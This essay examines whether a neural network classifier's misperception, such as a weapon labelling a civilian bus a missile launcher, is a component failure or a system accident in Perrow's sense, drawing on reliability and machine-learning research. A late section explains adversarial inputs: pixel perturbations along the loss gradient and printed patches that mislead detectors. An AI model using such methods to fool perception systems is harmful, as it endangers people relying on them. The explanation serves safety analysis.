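# Is a neural network's misperception a component failure or a system accident in Perrow's sense?

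## What did Perrow mean by a component failure and a system accident?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow divided accidents in technical systems into two main classes. In a component failure accident, one or more things go wrong and the consequences follow a path that the designers knew about. In a system accident, which Perrow also called a normal accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. Perrow developed this scheme for nuclear plants, chemical works, ships and aircraft, before engineers relied on neural networks to recognize objects. Neural networks are programs that learn their behavior from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

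Such programs are hard to fit into the scheme. Suppose a weapon carries an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each object in a camera picture to a class such as "truck", "bus" or "missile launcher". A civilian bus drives into view, the classifier labels it a missile launcher, and the weapon fires. The wrong label is a misperception, a term that also covers missing an object or detecting one that is not there. Investigators later find that the camera works, the processor ran every calculation correctly, the software matches the approved version, and the crew followed the manual.

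The investigators could call the classifier a bad component, since it is a single unit with one job and it gave the wrong answer. But they find nothing broken inside it, and an identical replacement would make the same mistake. They could instead look for an unforeseen interaction, but it is not obvious which failures interacted. The classification matters because the army can respond to a component failure by looking for a better component, whereas on Perrow's view better components will not rule out another system accident.

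### Components and levels

In *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999), Perrow used "component" broadly to cover six categories, which are design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment (DEPOSE). A pump, the checklist for starting it, the person who reads the checklist and the weather outside are all components. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect, so each of the six will fail at some time.

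Perrow's introductory example is an ordinary bad morning. Someone with a job interview runs late because of trouble with a coffee pot and, in the rush, locks the house and car keys inside the apartment. A friend has the spare key. The neighbor's car has a dead generator, and the buses are not running, so there are no taxis either. Each of these failures is trivial and normally has a backup. Perrow attributes the missed interview to the way the failures became linked that morning.

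Perrow also ranked the pieces of a system by size. Ohio University's *Book Review*, a teaching summary of the book, gives the ranking with examples from a nuclear plant. A part is a single item, such as a valve. A unit is a collection of parts that does one job, such as a steam generator. A subsystem combines several units. For example, the secondary cooling subsystem contains the steam generator, pumps, piping and water purification equipment. The system is the whole plant, with one or two dozen subsystems.

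These levels separate an incident from an accident. Perrow usually called a disruption an incident if it stayed within one part or unit, even when the plant had to shut down. An accident disrupts a subsystem or the whole system. Perrow also placed people at different levels, counting a miner as a part and a reactor operator as a subsystem. Residents downwind of a reactor are outside the system, like the passengers on the bus. Whether an event is an accident therefore depends on how far the damage spreads within the system, not on the number of victims.

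### The two definitions

According to the definitions that Ohio University reproduces from Perrow's book, a component failure accident begins when a part, a unit or a subsystem fails. There may be "one or more" such failures, and each leads to the next in a way that people had anticipated. A system accident involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures".

Because the definition says "one or more", a component failure accident can involve many failures, provided that each leads to the next in a way the designers anticipated. Both kinds of accident begin with the failure of a part. They differ in whether anyone anticipated how the failures would combine.

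Perrow's example of a component failure accident is the partial meltdown at the Fermi breeder reactor near Monroe, Michigan, a very complicated machine. Its builders had added pieces of zirconium sheet metal as a safety device because a safety committee insisted on it. The liquid sodium coolant tore one piece loose and carried it to where it blocked the flow, and part of the uranium fuel overheated and melted. The piece wasn't on the blueprints, so probably nobody had predicted this exact event. But any reactor engineer knows that a blocked coolant channel leads to overheating, which seems to be why Perrow classified it as a component failure accident. On this reading, "anticipated" refers to the type of link between failures, so an accident can be a component failure accident even if nobody predicted that particular event.

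Perrow drew the distinction slightly differently in an earlier article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). He contrasted normal accidents with "discrete" ones, in which a piece of equipment fails, or a designer or operator makes a limited error, and the system responds without further surprises. He allowed that a normal accident may have a single source, provided that source leads to events that nobody foresaw. The 1984 definition requires multiple failures, and in a late essay, *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he still wrote of "two or more". The versions agree if one original fault can cause others, which then interact. Still, the 1981 article gives more support than the later texts for calling a single wrong label a system accident.

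### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Whether failures are likely to interact in unanticipated ways depends on the structure of the system, which Perrow described with two variables.

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible ways. Its opposite is linearity, as on an assembly line, where a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A chemical plant, by contrast, may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, so trouble can surface far from where it began. Perrow did not count a crane dropping its load on a boiler as a complex interaction, even though it is unplanned, because an operator who sees that it is about to happen knows what will follow.

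Parts can interact in complex ways simply because they are close together. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* was traveling up the Mississippi when it grazed a submerged wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The wreck cut the hull exactly where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engine. The crew then fought the fire with water hoses, which spread the oil.

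In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow listed further sources of complexity, including feedback loops, controls that affect one another, indirect information about the state of the system, and common-mode connections, where one component serves several others and they all fail if it does. Another source is limited understanding of the process, especially in plants that transform materials instead of assembling them.

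Tight coupling is a lack of slack between parts, so a disturbance in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. A tightly coupled process allows no delay, its steps come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. The only dependable buffers and substitutes are those designers built in beforehand, whereas people can improvise in a loosely coupled system.

Perrow treated complexity and coupling as independent of each other. A dam is linear but tightly coupled. When one part fails, people can understand what is happening but may be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its teachers, students and committees affect one another in unplanned ways, but a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, the combination in which Perrow expected system accidents.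 He said the theory also applies to technologies such as aircraft, chemical plants and weapon systems.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper from MIT, argues instead that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity. The dam is a counterexample if Perrow described it correctly. Part of the disagreement comes from how coupling is defined, since the paper measures it by the number of links between parts, while Perrow measured it by how much slack the system has.

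Perrow warned against classifying whole systems as linear or complex. Strictly speaking, he wrote, those terms apply only to interactions, and most interactions in any system are linear. Ohio University gives rough figures: linear interactions may make up 90 percent of the total in systems prone to system accidents and 99 percent in others. Even the most linear system has one source of complex interactions, its environment, which acts on many parts at once.

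### Three Mile Island

Perrow built the theory on the accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. He wrote a paper about the accident for the President's Commission. The plant moved heat through two loops of water. Water in the primary loop ran through the reactor core under high pressure and passed its heat to the secondary loop, where the water turned to steam and drove a turbine.

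The first failure was a leak of perhaps a cup of water from a seal in the equipment that purified the secondary water. The leak probably caused the false signal that stopped two pumps. The turbine shut down, and the core lost its usual means of cooling. Emergency pumps started, as they should have, but the second failure was that they were pumping against valves that workers had closed during maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag covered one of the two indicator lights that might have alerted the operators, who took eight minutes to discover the closed valves.

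Temperature and pressure in the primary loop then rose. Control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction, but the fuel continued to give off heat from radioactive decay. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and stuck open, which was the third failure. The fourth was in the valve's indicator light on the control panel, which showed the valve as closed because it registered only the command to close, not the valve's position. All four failures had occurred within thirteen seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of coolant.

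The operators then made things worse by acting as they had been trained to. No instrument measured the water level in the core directly, so they relied on the pressurizer, a tank half full of water and half full of steam that absorbs shocks in the pipes. The water in the pressurizer was rising, so there seemed to be plenty of coolant, but steam was forming in the core. A pressurizer full of water cannot absorb shocks, and pipes may break. To avoid this, the operators cut back the emergency injection of water, which the core needed. In *Accidents, Normal* Perrow described their indications as "correct, but misleading". Over half of the core melted, and Perrow thought all of it might have melted if someone new to the control room had not seen the problem after about two hours.

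Any of the four failures would have been easy to handle on its own, and three of them had happened before. The plant's backups covered each failure alone but not the combination, and for the first hours the people in the control room did not know which failures had occurred together.

Perrow's own account from 1981 raises doubt about how unanticipated the Three Mile Island accident was. Sixteen months before it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had received a memo in which an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority described this course of events with remarkable accuracy, including the decision to cut back the injection. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also faced a stuck valve and cut back the injection. The core was not damaged because the reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity and the operators soon found the fault. An engineer at Babcock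 and Wilcox, which built both reactors, then proposed a warning to every plant with this equipment, but the company did not send it until after the Three Mile Island accident.

Perrow answered that such warnings stand out only in retrospect. Utilities were sending the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year, and an instruction helps only operators who know which kind of accident they are having. This defends the operators better than the manufacturer, which had the right memo in its own files. It also shows that the definition leaves unclear who must have failed to anticipate the sequence of failures. Ohio University's summary suggests that it is the designers and properly trained operators, so a sequence that one engineer has described in a memo can still count as unanticipated.

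### Why the classes call for different remedies

Component failure accidents are much more common than system accidents. By the time of the book, American nuclear plants were filing roughly 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow guessed that 90 percent of these were incidents and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the remaining accidents were system accidents, which would be 15 to 30 a year across the industry.

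Perrow believed that organizations could prevent component failure accidents with better parts, training and management. He thought they often don't because they are under pressure to produce, investigators have an interest in blaming the operators, and firms can easily pass the cost of accidents on to the public.

System accidents offer no such list of things to fix. The word "normal" refers to a property of the system, not to frequency: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." More safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts and connections. At Three Mile Island, one of the four failures was in a newly installed safety device, and at the Fermi reactor a safety device started the trouble. The remaining option is to change the system's structure by making interactions more linear and coupling looser. In 2012 Perrow recommended modules, which keep a failure from spreading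 and which engineers can test one at a time. He thought that society should give up systems that could cause a catastrophe and can be made neither more linear nor more loosely coupled, including existing nuclear power plants.

Liability also depends on the label. Perrow observed in 1981 that owners like to call an accident discrete, because they can then say that there was a fault, somebody has corrected it, and the system can keep running. Babcock and Wilcox took this position two months after Three Mile Island, saying that one valve had failed and the operators had mishandled it. The maker of the weapon that hit the bus would have a similar reason to blame one faulty classifier and say it had been replaced.

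Perrow applied the term "system accident" sparingly. He did not apply it to the *Challenger* space shuttle, the gas leak at Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill or, later, Fukushima, because in each case people had made large, avoidable mistakes. In a normal accident, he wrote in 2012, "everyone tries very hard to play safe". This makes more sense as a claim that even a careful company would sooner or later have had such an accident than as a requirement that the company was careful. Such a requirement would exclude Three Mile Island, where Perrow did not think the company had tried very hard. The company had left three auxiliary feedwater pumps out of service there, in violation of federal rules. Diligence is therefore a poor test of whether an accident was a component failure or a system accident.

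### Four tests

The definitions supply tests, but the answers depend on where an investigator draws the boundaries. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin (1999) pointed out that the same failure can count as a component failure or an interaction failure, depending on how one divides the system into subsystems. A stuck valve is one failed component to a plant's operator, but to the valve's manufacturer it may be a spring, a seal and some dirt that interacted. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* argues that an analyst can potentially define a system so that a normal accident did or did not take place. This is a serious objection to anyone who picks the boundary after seeing the result. The objection is weaker if the investigator fixes the boundary first and keeps to it through all four questions.

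1. How many failures were there? On the 1984 definition a single failure cannot make a system accident. Two or more leave both classes open.
2. Were the failures linked in an anticipated way? This question carries the most weight, because it alone separates the Fermi reactor from Three Mile Island. The anticipation that matters is that of the designers and trained operators, and it concerns the type of link.
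3. Could the operators understand the event while it was happening? Perrow wrote that a normal accident is generally, though not always, incomprehensible for some critical period. Confusion in the control room is therefore strong evidence of a system accident without being a requirement.
4. Did the event spread beyond one unit? If it did not, it was an incident, and neither class of accident applies.

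The fourth question looks the easiest to answer for the bus. The weapon acted on the classifier's error, so the error spread beyond the classifier, although nothing else in the weapon broke. The first question is much harder, because a wrong label might count as one failure, several, or none, depending on how the network produced it.

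## How does a trained network come to misclassify what it sees?

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers giving the brightness or color of each pixel. Layer by layer, it multiplies these numbers by adjustable factors called weights and combines the results, until the last layer produces a score for each class on a fixed list. A formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent. For example, scores of 2 for "bus", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "missile launcher" become shares of 67, 24 and 9 percent, and the classifier outputs the label "bus". An object that belongs to none of the classes still receives one of the labels, unless the designers have added a way to reject it.

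### Training

A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the network's weights. It starts with random weights and a large set of pictures that people have labeled. It runs the pictures through the network and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct labels. The usual loss for one picture is the negative natural logarithm of the share that the network gave the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the object is a bus and 2.41 if it is a missile launcher. The program calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the loss, changes all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times.

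Engineers also set aside some of the labeled pictures at random and use them only to test the finished network. A high score on this test set shows that the network has not just memorized the pictures it was trained on. But the training and test pictures come from the same collection. If nearly every missile launcher in the collection stands on bare earth, that is true of both sets, and the test cannot show whether the network would recognize a launcher on a city street.

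The loss depends only on the labels and the shares, so training does not distinguish a launch tube from the earth under the wheels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) formalized this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, where they define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. If the two classes are y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when the average of y × f(x) over the data is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the correct class. Training gives weight to useful features whether or not a person would consider them part of the object.

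### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right label in the training data but that the designers did not intend the network to use. A small example shows why training can favor shortcuts.

Suppose there are two equally common classes, missile launcher (+1) and bus (−1), and only two cues, shape and background, which also take the value +1 or −1. Shape matches the true class in 80 percent of the training pictures, and background matches it in 95 percent. Within each class the cues are independent, so a misleading shape does not make a misleading background more likely. The usefulness of shape, as defined above, is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.6, and the usefulness of background is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

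By Bayes' rule, the best way to combine independent cues is to weight each by its log-odds and add them up. The weight for shape is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 and the weight for background is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The total is therefore

1.39 × shape + 2.94 × background,

and the best guess is "missile launcher" if the total is positive and "bus" if it is negative. Because 2.94 is larger than 1.39, background always decides. Shape only makes the total larger or smaller. For a bus on bare earth, shape is −1 and background is +1, so the total is 1.55, which corresponds to a probability of 83 percent for "missile launcher". That estimate is correct for the training data. When the two cues disagree there, background is right 19 times for every 4 times that shape is right.

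With enough pictures, training with the usual loss arrives at these weights. How well they work depends on where people then use the network:

| Background in the new pictures | Accuracy of the trained rule | Accuracy of shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the class 95% of the time, as in training | 95% | 80% |
| Carries no information (matches 50% of the time) | 50% | 80% |
| Is reversed (matches 5% of the time) | 5% | 80% |

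In the reversed case, both cues point to the wrong class in 19 percent of the pictures, and the rule gives that class a probability of 99 percent. Yet the weights are correct for the data they were fitted to, and more pictures from the same collection would only make the estimates of 1.39 and 2.94 more precise. An engineer who compared the two rules on the test set would also choose the one that scores 95 percent over the one that scores 80 percent, which is the wrong choice for use elsewhere.

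In this example the network relies on the background because it is the better predictor. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows that a network can learn a shortcut even when the intended cue is just as good. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects elsewhere. It had learned to classify the objects by position. Shape would also have separated the training pictures perfectly, and nothing in the data indicated which cue the researchers intended.

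Geirhos and colleagues also described a medical case. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

The closest real counterpart to the shape-and-background example comes from radar, where a network learned to identify most vehicles in a test set from the ground around them. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been a benchmark for more than 25 years. Accuracy was 99.1 percent with whole images and 98.5 percent with only the central region containing the vehicle. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every training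 and test image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, accuracy was still 73.3 percent, against 10 percent for guessing.

Shaya repeated the test on a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, training on two simple scenes and testing on three cluttered ones. Accuracy on whole images was 96.8 percent in the familiar scenes and 22.8 percent in the new ones. Networks that received only the region around the vehicle reached 94.7 percent in the familiar scenes and 30.8 percent in the new ones. Including the rest of the background therefore raised accuracy by about two points in the familiar scenes but lowered it by eight in the new ones. The background outside that region does not explain most of the drop, because accuracy on the region alone also fell sharply. Some ground remained in the region, which was 80 pixels wide when a typical vehicle took up about 45, but the vehicles themselves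 may also produce different radar images in a cluttered scene.

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. They assigned each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, its own compression setting, and varied the share of training pictures that followed the assignment. The stronger the link, the more a picture's compression affected the network's label. With strong links, accuracy rose on test pictures that had the same link and fell on ordinary ones, as in the table above. ImageNet already contains weaker links of this kind that no one put there. Blurring, recoloring and removing color from pictures during training made the networks less sensitive to such traces.

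The visual cue that a network relies on varies with its training and its field, so a result for one network cannot be assumed to hold for another. Geirhos and colleagues reported that standard networks depend strongly on surface texture and largely ignore an object's overall shape, so that they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant". Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that the texture in those pictures also covered the background, which made it an unusually strong cue. They instead removed one kind of cue at a time. An older type of network kept 80 percent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28 percent when they cut the picture into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. A newer network kept 65 percent after the shuffling, and people kept 76 percent. Networks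 for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than networks for ordinary photographs.

Vision-language models also rely on shortcuts. According to *SpurLens* (2025), they recognize objects much less often when the usual accompanying cues are missing, and report objects that are absent when those cues are present.

An investigator who looks only at the misclassified picture may not find the shortcut. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to identify sheep by a red patch in the training pictures. It then labeled an ordinary sheep as a cow because the patch was missing. A standard tool that highlights the image regions behind a decision could not reveal this because the patch was not in the picture. The researchers found the patch by tracing the decision back to the most influential training picture.

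### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. A shift does harm only if it changes something the network uses. In the worked example, a rule based on shape alone would score 80 percent both before and after the backgrounds changed.

A small difference can be enough. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reported on new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Although the new sets closely followed the original procedures, existing classifiers were significantly less accurate on them. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, so the old scores still indicated which network was better but overestimated how often it would be right.

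For years the standard test of larger shifts was ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise, simulated snow and similar damage to ordinary photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *LAION-C* that such damage is no longer a shift for models trained on huge collections of pictures from the web, because those collections already contain blurred and noisy pictures. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. One large model that correctly labeled 99.8 percent of the undistorted pictures scored between 24.6 and 88.2 percent on the six distortions. After further training on pictures with these distortions, it scored between 67.4 and 97.8 percent, so the distorted pictures still contained much of the information it needed.

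Li and colleagues also tested 19 people, and the best models matched or beat the best of them. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead. So current networks don't fail on everything unfamiliar. But what is unfamiliar to a network depends on its training data, and the engineers who use a web-trained model may not know what that data contained.

Networks can still misclassify common objects that appear in unusual forms or places. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on 40,000 such cases and found notably lower accuracy than on ordinary ones. It selected cases with objects that other models had failed to recognize, so the result shows that hard cases exist among everyday categories, but not how often a camera would capture them.

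For radar, a change in viewing angle alone can be a severe shift. Shaya trained networks on images taken from some angles above the ground and tested them at others, keeping the number of training images the same. Networks trained at one angle were 83 to 89 percent accurate at that angle. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent when it was 30 degrees away, and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away.

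Filling only some of the gaps in the training data lowered accuracy for the classes left out. In one test, all 40 vehicle types had training images at 15 degrees, and 30 of them also had images at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, accuracy for the other ten types was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had training images at that angle. The network labeled about nine in ten of those ten types' images as one of the 30 types. Shaya's explanation is that the network had learned to treat the look of a steep radar image as a cue for those 30. A user who checked the network at that angle on the well-covered types would have seen it do fairly well, with 69 percent correct.

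### Underspecification

In the worked example, one rule fits the training data best. Any network that fits the data well will classify by background, and all copies will have the same defect. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure and distinguish it from a problem they named underspecification. Training is underspecified when many different sets of weights would score equally well on the test set but behave differently in use. The stars and moons are a simple case, because a rule based on position and a rule based on shape would both have scored perfectly.

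To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet with the same design, pictures and training procedure. The networks differed only in the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the starting weights and other random choices during training. On the ordinary test set, they were almost equally accurate, with an average accuracy of 75.9 percent and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large.

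The fall in average accuracy from 75.9 percent on ordinary pictures to 19.7 percent on pixelated ones is the effect of a distribution shift on all the networks. The wider spread on pixelated pictures comes from underspecification. The seed had made some networks better at handling pixelation than others, but the ordinary test gave almost no indication of which, so an engineer who picked the network with the highest test score would have picked more or less at random with respect to pixelation. A larger model that had first trained on 300 million other pictures averaged 55.5 percent on pixelated pictures, but its spread on them was still about nine times its spread on ordinary ones.

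The same group found this problem in a practical system for detecting eye disease. Ten networks that differed only in the randomness of their last stage of training performed about equally well on pictures from familiar types of camera, but their results varied more on a camera type that was absent from the training data. A hospital that installed one of these networks could not have told from the usual test how well it would perform on the unfamiliar camera.

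Later studies confirm the problem and suggest that its size depends on the model. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes medical models that are equally accurate overall but give conflicting predictions for individual patients. Conflicts were less common among larger models that were also more accurate, and among groups of models that withheld an answer when their members disagreed. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) repeated the final training of four chest X-ray models with three new seeds. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, two models' scores hardly changed, with standard deviations of at most 0.001. Another model averaged 0.579 with the new seeds, down from 0.616 with the original one. This difference was visible on the ordinary test, so it is weaker evidence than a difference that appears only in use.

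Deliberate choices matter as well as chance. Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, found that networks with the same architecture depended on irrelevant cues to very different degrees when they were trained by different methods. Standard rankings can hide this dependence. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, compared 18 vision-language models on questions about whether an object was in a picture. Some questions concerned random objects, and others concerned objects that the scene suggested, such as a remote control in a living room. Half of the suggested objects were absent. The models' ranking by errors on the random objects was almost unrelated to their ranking by how often they reported suggested objects that were absent.

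As a remedy, D'Amour and colleagues proposed testing explicitly for the behavior an application needs, with pictures chosen to reveal differences between networks that score alike on the ordinary test. Such a test covers only the differences somebody thought to include, so a test for pixelation does not show how a network will handle pictures from an unfamiliar camera.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a network mislabel it. Training calculates how to change the network's weights to reduce the loss. In the classic version of the attack, the attacker uses the same calculation but keeps the weights fixed and changes each pixel of the picture very slightly in the direction that increases the loss. A person notices no difference, but the label changes, and the network often assigns the wrong class a probability close to 100 percent.

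Many researchers had regarded such inputs as flukes caused by the large number of pixels or by quirks in the training data. Ilyas and colleagues tested a different explanation, that the tiny changes contain patterns that really do predict the class. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, they chose a new class at random, altered the photograph imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabeled it to match. To a person, the resulting training set looked like nonsense, with dogs labeled as ships and frogs as trucks.

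A new network trained on this set classified 63.3 percent of normal, correctly labeled photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for a network trained on normal data. In a harder version of the experiment, each class always received the same wrong label, so every visible cue pointed consistently to the wrong class. A network that had learned only the visible cues would have been wrong almost every time on normal photographs, but the network trained on this version still scored 43.7 percent. The imperceptible patterns must therefore also occur in ordinary photographs, where they help to identify the object.

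This makes an adversarial input similar to a shortcut. Ilyas and colleagues call a useful feature robust if it still points to the correct class on average after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. In the worked example, suppose an attacker can change the background of any picture but not the shape. Background then points to the wrong class every time and the trained rule's accuracy drops to zero, while shape is as useful as before. Engineers can reduce the weakness by including the attacker's changes in training, so that features that are easy to reverse no longer lower the loss.

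The explanation does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial inputs could have other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes inputs that exploit patterns in the data from those that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. The second kind contains nothing that would help another network learn the classes. The first kind helps explain why an input made for one network often misleads others. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) cites this effect as evidence of a systematic weakness rather than an isolated programming error.

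Attackers without access to the pixels can instead place a printed patch in front of the camera. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports tests of such patches on current object detectors and vision-language models. On pictures similar to those the patches were made for, one vision-language model missed the object in 56.7 percent of cases. On street scenes from a different collection, it missed only 4.6 percent, but its overall failure rate fell much less. In most of the remaining failures, it put the object in the wrong place or reported a different object. These errors are harder to catch than a missing object because the next stage of the system receives what looks like a normal detection.

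## Has a component failed if the network did what it was trained to do?

Engineers who build a weapon treat its image classifier as one part. They give it a version number, test it, install it, and replace it if they are not satisfied. Standards bodies treat it as one part too. According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an AI system as an "item or element" that uses one or more AI models in ISO/PAS 8800, its specification for AI in road vehicles. On this view, the wrong label on the bus is like a false reading from a pressure gauge.

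In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) considers a network that looks for No Entry signs in video from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. Other software confirms a sign if the network detects it in enough of 12 images, and a controller then alerts the pilots. Engineers analyze the effects of a missed sign before the aircraft moves. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts lead to the loss of a function, and the network's misses form one branch. The network's maximum failure rate is set at 4 in 10,000 flights, which drops to 2 in 10,000 after accounting for an average flight of four hours with two signs.

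An engineer could draw the same kind of tree for the weapon. The designers intended the label to pass through the targeting software to the weapon, and they know that a false "missile launcher" label can make the weapon fire at a civilian vehicle. The error therefore spreads along a path they designed, as Perrow's definition of a component failure accident requires. They also expect some wrong labels, because no available classifier is perfect. They can reduce the number with better pictures, tests or networks, the kinds of remedy Perrow recommended for component failures.

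### A known rate and an unknown case

Suppose that in tests the classifier labels 1 percent of civilian vehicles as hostile, and the weapon will encounter 10,000 civilian vehicles. The expected number of errors is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so the total will fall between 80 and 120 about 95 percent of the time. The chance of no errors is 0.99 to the power of 10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The designers can be practically certain that the classifier will mislabel some vehicles, but they can't tell from the error rate which ones.

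Whether this counts as anticipating the error is debatable. Engineers who know that one valve in a hundred sticks each year don't know which one will stick either, and nobody calls a stuck valve a system accident. As with the Fermi reactor, the question is whether the designers anticipated the type of link between failures. The link between a wrong label and a shot is well understood, so the case for component failure is strong so far.

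But the comparison with valves has a weakness. A network whose weights no longer change is deterministic. As Pai points out, the same input always produces the same output, right or wrong, so chance enters only through what the camera happens to see. Pai therefore defines the probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ w(x) × P(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, P(x) is the probability of meeting input x, and w(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The error rate thus depends on the surroundings as much as on the network.

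Suppose the network has learned to rely on the background. It labels every bus on bare earth a missile launcher and gets everything else right. In the test area, such buses make up 1 percent of civilian vehicles, so the designers measure an error rate of 1 percent and predict 100 errors per 10,000 civilian vehicles. The army then moves the weapon to a district with dirt roads, where such buses make up 20 percent. The network now makes 2,000 errors per 10,000, although its weights have not changed. The same bus gets the wrong label every time it drives past on the dirt road.

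Giving the network several images of a sign does not necessarily help. Suppose the aircraft system needed only one detection in 12 images to confirm a sign, and the network missed the sign in 10 percent of images. If the misses were independent, the system would miss only one sign in a trillion. But if one sign in ten were of a kind the network never recognized, and it recognized all the others, the miss rate per image would still be 10 percent, and the system would miss one sign in ten.

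An error rate is therefore good evidence of anticipation only for the conditions in which somebody measured it. Under those conditions, a wrong label is an expected failure of a part, like a stuck valve. Under other conditions, the designers still know what a wrong label can lead to, so the accident may still count as a component failure under Perrow's definition. But they may have provided only enough people to check 100 doubtful targets, which is too few if there are 2,000.

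### Faults, errors and failures

The argument so far depends on a wrong label being a failure. The manufacturer could deny that it is, because investigators found nothing broken and the network calculated its output correctly from its weights. The weights may also have been the best fit to the training pictures, as in the shape-and-background example.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the source of the usual vocabulary of computer reliability. It defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant until a particular input activates it. When one component fails, its wrong output is a fault for the next component,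 which may then fail too.

In the case of the bus, the fault lies in the weights that let the background determine the label, and it entered the network during development. It is dormant while buses drive on asphalt, and a bus on bare earth activates it. The error is the high internal score for "missile launcher". The classifier fails when it sends that label to the targeting software. The label is an external fault for that software, and the weapon fails when it fires on the bus.

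For Avižienis and colleagues, correct service means performing the system's function, whatever the written specification requires. A service can therefore comply with its specification and still fail, if the specification describes the function inadequately. They call that inadequacy a specification fault. The classifier's function is to tell launchers from buses. The training pictures and the loss describe that function only imperfectly, so the network can fit them closely and still fail, which is a good answer to the manufacturer.

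Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that failures can be "subjective and disputable", because people may recognize a failure only by its consequences. They also count some bad trade-offs as faults, and say that developers often discover only after a failure that a decision was a fault. Releasing a classifier with a known weakness could be such a decision.

Other definitions give the manufacturer a better argument. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that the meanings of "fault" and "failure" vary between standards. It adopts a definition under which a system fails if it can no longer perform a required function or cannot perform "within specified limits". If the contract allows wrong labels for 1 percent of civilian vehicles, a classifier that mislabels 100 in 10,000 is within its limits.

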